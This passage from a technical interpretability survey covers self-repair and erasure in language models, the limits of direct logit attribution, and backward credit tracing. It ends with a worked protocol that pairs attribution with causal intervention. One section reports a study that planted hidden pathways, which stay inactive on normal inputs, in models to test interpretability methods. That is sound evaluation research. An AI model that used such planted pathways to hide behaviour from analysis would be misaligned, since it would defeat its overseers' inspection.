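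Later components compensated for the ablation in two ways. In one example, ablating the attention sublayer in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention sublayers hardly changed. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, also lowered it less. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

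The compensation was also predictable for some layers. For attention in layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the later response explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of that response came from MLPs. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones, so a list of direct contributions would miss most of their influence.

### Erasure

The MLPs' response is an example of erasure, in which a later component reads an earlier component's output and subtracts some of it. Rushing and Nanda illustrate it with a component that contributes x to a logit and a later one that responds with −0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing the first component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The measured self-repair is 0.7x, even though no other component has started doing what the removed one did.

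To measure how common self-repair is on ordinary text, one study ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of The Pile, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell by less, on average, than the head had contributed. Repair varied widely between tokens, from very little on some to so much on others that removing a head with a positive contribution raised the correct token's logit. For one head in Pythia-410M with substantial contributions, the size of the contribution did not clearly predict the effect of removing the head.

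A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head and looked at the tokens where it had contributed most. On more than 40% of them, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution. In a similar experiment on Pythia-160M, the neurons that compensated most usually had negative contributions that became less negative after the ablation, as the erasure account predicts.

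This finding needs qualifying, because they picked the most helpful neurons separately for each token. They estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed a little, in directions that mostly cancelled out. The largest helpful changes can therefore add up to more than the whole repair. The most helpful neurons also differed between texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

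### A contribution that later heads remove

Erasure can make direct logit attribution misleading even without ablation. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in the four-layer model GELU-4L. One first-layer head writes a vector that stays in the residual stream through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads write in the opposite direction and together typically remove 90.7% of the vector.

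Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to this vector by subtracting it from the input to the heads' values, the vectors that a head copies from the positions it attends to. About 91% of the vector then remained in the residual stream after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% in a normal run.

In contributions to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens, the six later heads offset an average of about 0.61 logits for every logit attributed to the first-layer head. Both entries are correct as parts of the sum, but listing them separately makes the heads appear to work strongly against each other. Adding the first head's write to the later heads' response to it better shows what the first head supplies to the final stream.

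Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts that give the first-layer head a sizeable contribution. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The head's attributed contribution favoured "bottom" over "top", but it didn't change when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text. The contributions of four other heads changed greatly in the same test.

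They conclude that the head does not directly contribute to these predictions. More accurately, it adds roughly the same amount whatever the text, so it can't explain why the model chose "bottom" here. The examples come from one small model, and they chose target tokens that matched the head's output, so the examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### A switch or a steady response?

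Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent repair comes from components that were already opposing the removed signal, whereas the term "backup" suggests a component that does nothing until another one fails. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these possibilities because it compares only two states.

They therefore gradually changed the signal from the one or two neurons behind most of each model's true-or-false verdict. A variable λ is 1 when these neurons have their actual activations, −1 when they have their activations on the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 halfway between. For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues measured its effect on the answer at several values of λ and fitted

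effect = own + γ × λ.

If γ is negative, the component works against the signal and is called a counterweight. For example, a component with an own value of 0.3 and a γ of −0.3 has an effect of 0 in the intact model and 0.3 at the midpoint. Someone who compared only these two states might conclude that the component had switched on, although it follows the same rule throughout.

Across four models, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. When the signal in two of GPT-2 Small's three name movers was varied, seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit responded linearly. All seven were counterweights, including five of the seven heads classed as backup name movers. One of the negative name movers had the steepest slope, about seven times the next largest.

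This is good evidence that many supposed backups respond in proportion to the signal, at least for moderate changes. It's weaker evidence that the relationship is an exact straight line, because curves predicted the withheld measurements better and the responses levelled off when λ went far below −1. Ordinary ablations can fall outside the range from 1 to −1. Replacing one name mover's output with its average did so for 40% of sentence pairs. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components might still switch on only after an ablation.

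Rushing and Nanda suggest another reason for the redundancy, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer acts to reduce the remaining error, so a later head can do a task that an earlier head left undone. They found that backup name movers start moving names when given the stream that the earlier name movers normally read, which supports this. But heads that perform more basic tasks, such as induction heads, don't seem to have replacements, so the hypothesis applies to some components at most.

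Further training can change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one name mover increased steadily and then shifted abruptly as a model was trained further on the indirect object task.

### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested whether repair depends on model size. They used the indirect object task and removed heads that retrieve the correct name. They then split the fall in the correct name's lead exactly:

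fall in lead = contribution removed − weaker suppression − other components' response − effect of the final normalisation.

Some heads suppress a name the model is about to predict by lowering its logit. If they lower it less after other heads are removed, the name's lead recovers. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the lead recovered by 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other components for 0.51, and the final normalisation for the remaining 0.14 or so.

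One comparison used six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. When the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model's lead rose by 0.05 logits, while the 12-billion-parameter model's lead fell by 0.38. One reason is that the small model's suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large model, so they can make up for more of the loss by subtracting less.

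In a second experiment, they prevented selected heads from responding by holding their outputs at the original values. The table gives the results in logits. A negative fall means the lead grew.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in lead | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
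| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The larger models still have backups. Holding them fixed in the 12B model increased the fall by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all its remaining attention heads, excluding the suppression heads, was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a response spread over many heads may include changes that cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

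In the three largest models, when both groups were held, the fall was clearly larger than the contribution removed. McGrath and colleagues had originally expected ablation to have this result. The removed heads probably also supply information to later components, and the repair normally hides part of the effect of losing that information.

The 6.9B Pythia model made up for about a third of the removed contribution, whereas McGrath and colleagues found about 70% in the middle layers of a model of similar size. They used factual prompts and ablated whole layers, so the task and the size of the ablated component may matter as much as the size of the model. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that large models repair themselves less in general.

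### When the repair is complete

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large contribution and complete repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The answer depends on how the compensation works. McGrath and colleagues describe two simple mechanisms that give a total effect of zero. The table shows the resulting logit, ignoring normalisation, when a head contributes 1 logit and a later component either erases this contribution completely or can replace it completely.

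| Later component | Nothing removed | Head removed | Later component removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erases the head's write | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Replaces the head if it is missing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The head has the same contribution and the same total effect in both rows. With erasure, its write doesn't change the logit in a normal run, so the head is irrelevant to this prediction. With a backup, the head supplies the logit in a normal run, but the backup would supply it if the head were removed. This makes the head a cause of the answer, but not a necessary one. Removing both components distinguishes the two cases, because the logit stays at 0 with erasure and falls from 1 to 0 with a backup.

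Testing pairs requires knowing which later component to remove, which may not be possible to identify from measurements on the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and a useless component can have identical activations, gradients and individual ablation effects. The best intact-model score they tried ranked a backup name mover above another head only 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

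Their own method avoids this problem by removing the name movers first. As a control, they instead removed other groups of three heads at similar depths, chosen because removing them caused similar damage. The ranking then placed backups above other heads only 40% of the time, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers and not to damage in general. But the analyst must already know which heads to remove first.

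Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because the researcher only has to decide whether a component belongs to the circuit, and repair on ordinary text is usually incomplete. On narrow tasks, however, repair can be nearly complete. If Wang and colleagues had judged the name movers by the total effect of removing them, they might have concluded from a fall of 5% that these heads hardly mattered. Path patching identified the name movers because it kept all other heads, including the backups, at their original outputs.

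## What a record of contributions does not explain

An exact decomposition accounts for every part of a logit in one run. But it may not explain why the model gave one answer rather than another, because that explanation is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether certain activations tend to accompany a refusal. The middle rung covers interventions, such as whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a harmful request that it actually answered. Evidence from one rung doesn't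 support claims on the rung above. A table of contributions comes from an unmodified run, so it belongs on the lowest rung even if its arithmetic is exact.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about components, since an analyst can rerun the prompt with one head's output changed. It is more convincing for claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmless, because nobody knows exactly which activations to change.

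### One record, two explanations

In the four-coordinate example, head A contributes 1.0 to the target's lead over its rival, and the remaining components E contribute −0.333. Suppose two models have these same component outputs on one prompt, but both rank the rival above the target on a similar prompt. In Model 1, A writes (3, 0, 0, 0) on both prompts, while E's output changes from (1, 2, 0, 0) to (−1, 4, 0, 0). In Model 2, E's output stays the same, while A's output changes to (1, 2, 0, 0). Neuron N writes 4 and σ is 3 in every case.

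| Contribution to the target's lead | Original prompt, both models | Similar prompt, Model 1 | Similar prompt, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.333 |
| Remaining components E | −0.333 | −1.667 | −0.333 |
| Neuron N | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target's lead | 0.667 | −0.667 | −0.667 |

A is the largest contributor on the original prompt in both models, but it explains the different answers only in Model 2. Removing A from the original run lowers the lead by 1.103 in both models, so it doesn't distinguish them. Replacing A's output with its output on the similar prompt lowers the lead by 1.333 in Model 2 and doesn't change it in Model 1. Whether the model preferred the target "because of A" therefore depends on what the analyst compares the run with.

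A perfect reconstruction of the model's output can also be uninformative. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which splits a small language model's weights into simpler parts, gives an extreme example. For each text in a dataset, someone could invent a separate part that reproduces the model's output on that text and count it as active only there. These parts would match every output, but they would form a lookup table unrelated to how the model computes its outputs.

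Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that a graph of influences doesn't describe the computation. It shows how strongly one part affected another in a given run, but not the function that connects them. If a neuron's input is 2 and its output is 2, the neuron might be copying its input, halving the input's square or always outputting 2. If the input fell to 1, these functions would output 1, 0.5 and 2 respectively.

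The theorem mentioned earlier from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) applies only if we make no strong assumptions about the training method or the data. It rules out a general guarantee that attribution methods predict the effects of interventions. They might still predict these effects well in trained language models, but experiments would have to test this.

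### Tracing credit backward through one run

UNPACK, the backward-tracing algorithm by Chen and colleagues described earlier, is a good test case because it goes well beyond direct contributions without changing anything in the model. It starts from the components' normalised contributions and passes this credit back to the input embeddings, holding σ, the attention weights and the neurons' activations at their values in the run. At each component, it splits the credit in two steps:

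1. It divides a head's credit among the positions the head read from, and an MLP's credit among its neurons, according to how much each supplied in the relevant direction.
2. It passes each share to the earlier components responsible for it. For a neuron, these are the components that contributed to its input. For a head, a third of the credit goes to the components behind its query, a third to those behind its keys and a third to those behind its values.

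Only the starting contributions are an exact decomposition of the logit. The equal thirds are a convention, and so is the way the algorithm handles contributions that nearly cancel. Suppose two components contribute 5 and −4.9 to a neuron's input. Dividing each by their sum of 0.1 would multiply the credit by 50 and −49. UNPACK instead uses a divisor of at least 80% of the sum of the absolute values, so the divisor here is 7.92. The components then get 0.63 and −0.62 of the credit, which add up to only about 0.01 of it. Without this limit, the ranking of input words was no better than chance on a small test set.

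Chen and colleagues tested how well connection strengths predict the effects of ablation. For each component, they measured how much its vector affected later attention scores and the inputs of later neurons. They then subtracted the vector from the input to all later attention sublayers, or to all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. In five Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation between connection strength and ablation effect within a layer was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. A rank correlation of 1 means that both measurements put the components in the same order.

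This is good evidence that measurements from an unmodified run can predict the effects of interventions, but it doesn't test the backward tracing, because the connection strengths don't depend on the tracing. The test also used only five components per layer, which Chen and colleagues chose to cover the range of scores. A typical selection would include more components with similar scores, which are harder to rank.

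The better test of the tracing is whether it finds connections that researchers had already established by intervention. On 100 prompts from the indirect object task, Chen and colleagues started the tracing at particular heads in GPT-2 Small and ranked the earlier heads by the credit they received. The highest-ranked S-inhibition head had a median rank of 1 at the name movers' queries, where it appeared in every case, and 10 at their keys, where it appeared in 48% of cases. This matches the path patching result that S-inhibition heads work through the queries. The tracing also recovered the other two connections they checked, with the expected type of head at a median rank of 3 or better.

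These rankings leave out the heads in layer 0, the first layer. With those heads included, the best S-inhibition head falls to third at the name movers' queries, and the previous-token heads fall from third to seventh at the induction heads' keys.

### High credit on every prompt

To find out why layer-0 heads ranked so highly, Chen and colleagues made control prompts that were similar to the originals but repeated no name. The table shows the share of credit that four heads received when tracing started at the S-inhibition heads.

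| Head | Role in the known circuit | Name repeated | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Detects a repeated name | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction head | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Layer 0, head 11 | None | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| Layer 0, head 1 | Detects a repeated name | 10.8% | 14.7% |

The heads in layers 3 and 5 lost more than 90% of their credit on prompts without the task. The layer-0 heads had the most credit on both kinds of prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads act like a bias term, a constant that the model adds whatever the input. An analyst who saw only the original prompts would have concluded that layer 0 was the main source of information about the repeated name.

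A component with constant credit can still be necessary. In the ablation test on ordinary text, removing early components from the inputs to later MLPs generally did the most damage, and removing the embedding raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 1,000. A layer-0 head may be essential to every prediction without explaining why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John".

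Head 1 of layer 0, in the last row of the table, is harder to interpret. Earlier intervention experiments had placed it in the circuit, yet its share of the credit rose on the control prompts. What the head writes may change in a way that the amount of credit doesn't show, or the head may do similar work on every text. Control prompts are therefore useful for finding components whose role changes with the task, but they aren't enough to rule out the others.

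Controls can also reveal an effect that the sign of a contribution hides. The second "John" got 7.3% of the positive credit for predicting "John", even though S-inhibition heads use that token to suppress "John" as an answer. On the control prompts, the name in the same position got 23.9% for predicting itself and 8.7% for predicting an unrelated name. The second "John" therefore supported its own name no more than a name in that position would support an unrelated one, which is consistent with suppression cancelling the usual tendency to copy.

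Some tasks don't have an obvious control. Chen and colleagues also traced a task in which the model completes a date range with a later year. They found most of the expected connections near rank 10 when they included layer 0 and within the top four when they excluded it. They had no matching prompt without the task, so they couldn't check whether the layer-0 components were again behaving like a constant.

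### Large contributions from the wrong place

Gema and colleagues tested whether heads with large contributions matter simply because they raise the answer's logit. If so, disabling any group of such heads should harm the model's answers, wherever in the text their contributions come from. According to the paper, the heads they ranked lowest also made large contributions, but mostly from irrelevant positions.

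Disabling up to 50 of these heads left the answers about as good as before, and did no more harm than disabling random heads. By contrast, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads had ruined the answers in Qwen3-8B. A large contribution is therefore not enough to make a head important for this task. It also matters which part of the text the contribution depends on.

The ablation method may explain part of the contrast. Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with its average, so the head's attention no longer varied with the query. This would disable a head that finds one passage, but a head that already gathers similar information from everywhere might still write nearly the same vector. The result shows that the model could do without the low-scoring heads' selective attention, but it may still have needed their contributions. Replacing the heads' outputs instead of their queries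 would test this.

On two models, Gema and colleagues also compared their ranking with one from patching the activations of one head at a time. The two top-ten lists shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, although both methods mostly chose heads in late layers. In Gemma-3-12B, several layer-0 heads were on the contribution list but not the patching list. Later components may cancel what these heads write, or other heads may compensate when one is patched. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Gema and colleagues recommend treating the top heads as important as a group, not individually.

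### Why one correlation was only 0.39

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tried to include indirect effects without rerunning the model for each component. Their method carries the target's unembedding vector backward through the network, holding each σ fixed and replacing the nonlinear steps with linear approximations. The vector at each point represents the direction that would raise the target's logit through the rest of the network. A component's score is the dot product of its output with that vector.

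Jantsch and colleagues compared the scores with activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the indirect object task. The rank correlation was only 0.39 across all heads, but 0.905 among those that had a noticeable effect when patched. Among those heads, the two methods also always agreed on whether the head helped or hurt. The researchers explain that about 900 heads had almost no effect, so tiny amounts of noise determined their order.

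The arithmetic supports this explanation. If the two methods agreed perfectly on the 124 heads with the strongest effects and ordered the other 900 at random, the rank correlation would be about

1 − (900/1024)³ = 0.32.

A value of 0.39 is therefore compatible with near-perfect agreement on the heads that matter. But the figure of 0.905 depends on knowing which heads those are, and Jantsch and colleagues knew this only from the patching. For someone who has only the scores, the overlap between the two top-20 lists is more useful. The lists shared 14 heads, so six of the 20 would be wrong if patching is the standard.

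The method also explains only one logit, so it can miss components that work by lowering the logit of a competing token. Jantsch and colleagues mention the negative name movers as an example and suggest that a different propagation target could include such components.

Another experiment by Jantsch and colleagues shows that an exact decomposition can predict interventions worse than an approximate one. *DePass* (2025) splits the model's internal vectors into parts and carries the parts forward with attention weights and MLP activations fixed, so the parts add up to the original vectors. The scores from Layer-wise Target Propagation don't add up exactly, because its approximation of softmax loses some of the total. The experiment used both methods to rank the input words in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each ranking was judged by how much of the correct token's probability remained when the model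 was given only the top-ranked words, minus how much remained when those words were removed.

| Ranking | Facts | Questions about a passage | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| *DePass* | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

*DePass* did much better than chance on the passages but worse than chance on the reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. The test replaces words with vectors of zeros, which the model never receives in normal use, so the test itself may have caused part of the failure.

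### The case for contributions

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls causal interventions the gold standard for finding important components, but also "computationally intensive". According to Gema and colleagues, patching every head separately takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as their own scoring method. On long question-answering passages, Jantsch and colleagues' method took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching.

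Patching also requires a second prompt that differs in the right way, while contributions can be computed from the prompt under study alone. An analyst investigating one strange output from a deployed model may find it hard to construct a suitable second prompt. Contributions can narrow hundreds of heads to a few worth testing, and the results from Pythia and Llama suggest that they often do this well.

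Interventions can mislead too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods often put a model into states that it doesn't reach on its own. Suppose a model's normal states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for nearly every shape if an experimenter patches enough combinations.

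Moving activations outside their normal range is harmless if the change doesn't affect the rest of the network. Otherwise, it may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and the experimenter may get the expected answer for the wrong reason. Normalisation makes harmless changes rarer, because a change in directions to which the unembedding is insensitive can still alter σ, as neuron N does.

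Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this risk by planting hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any test prompt, but could fire when an intervention produced an unusual state. One method they used, distributed alignment search, trains a direction in the model's activations until swapping values along it changes the answer as intended. When they trained such directions on models with the more easily detectable kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps on a pronoun task worked mainly through those pathways.

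The same problem was rare in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a test of subject-verb agreement when the search couldn't use the direction the model normally relies on. The check can miss a pathway in which every neuron has a normal value but the combination is unusual, so the true rates may be higher.

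These results are more worrying for methods that search for an intervention that works than for copying a head's output from another prompt. A copied output is one the model does produce, although its combination with the other outputs may be new. The results don't directly measure the risk from setting an output to zero.

Keeping the model in its normal state doesn't remove all error either. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that gradients underestimate influence through an attention head that already gives nearly all its weight to one position. Suppose two positions have attention scores of 10 and 0, so the first gets 99.995% of the weight. Lowering the first position's score to 0 would reduce its weight to 50%, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.05 percentage points. A method that freezes the attention weights and traces only the values would record no influence on where the head attends.

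### A worked protocol

Contributions and interventions work best when used in sequence. The following example uses Model 2, except that neuron N is in a later layer than A and writes in proportion to the normalised value of coordinate 1, as in the discussion of total effects. N therefore writes 4 on the original prompt and 2 on the control prompt. The aim is to explain why the model ranks the target above the rival on the original prompt but below it on the control prompt.

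The first check is whether the parts sum. On the original prompt, the contributions to the target's lead are 1.000, −0.333 and 0. They add up to 0.667, which matches the model's output. In a real model, the analyst should also compare the vectors.

**2. Compare with a control prompt.** The comparison should include the raw outputs as well as the contributions.

| | Original output | Original contribution | Control output | Control contribution |
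|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 1.000 | (1, 2, 0, 0) | −0.408 |
| Remaining components E | (1, 2, 0, 0) | −0.333 | (1, 2, 0, 0) | −0.408 |
| Neuron N | (0, 0, 0, 4) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0 |
| Total | (4, 2, 0, 4) | 0.667 | (2, 4, 0, 2) | −0.816 |

E's output is the same on both prompts, but its contribution changes because σ falls from 3 to 2.449. N's output halves, but its contribution is zero on both prompts. Comparing the raw outputs therefore points to A and N as the components to test, whereas comparing the contributions alone would have pointed to A and E.

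**3. Intervene on the leading candidates.** The analyst copies outputs from the control run into the original run.

| Change to the original run | Target's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.667 |
| A's output replaced, N held at 4 | −0.667 |
| A's output replaced, N free to respond | −0.816 |
| N's output replaced | 0.816 |

Replacing A's output reverses the model's preference and, if N is free to change in response, reproduces the control result exactly. Replacing only N's output increases the rival's lead, so N's change can't explain why the model switched to the rival. In a real model, the analyst should repeat the test on many pairs of prompts and compare the candidates with an equal number of randomly chosen heads. Replacing the leading candidates together also helps, in case some compensate for others.

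**4. A study should state which effect it measured.** Joshi and colleagues recommend naming the exact quantity that a study estimates (the estimand). In this example, a full statement would be "On this pair of prompts, replacing A's output with its output on the control prompt, while letting N and the final σ respond, lowered the target's lead over the rival by 1.483." The same replacement with N held fixed would have given 1.333. Deleting A's output would have given 1.103 with N fixed and 1.333 with N free to respond, and A's normalised contribution was 1.000. If a study reported only that A had "an effect of 1.3", readers couldn't tell whether A's output had been deleted or replaced.
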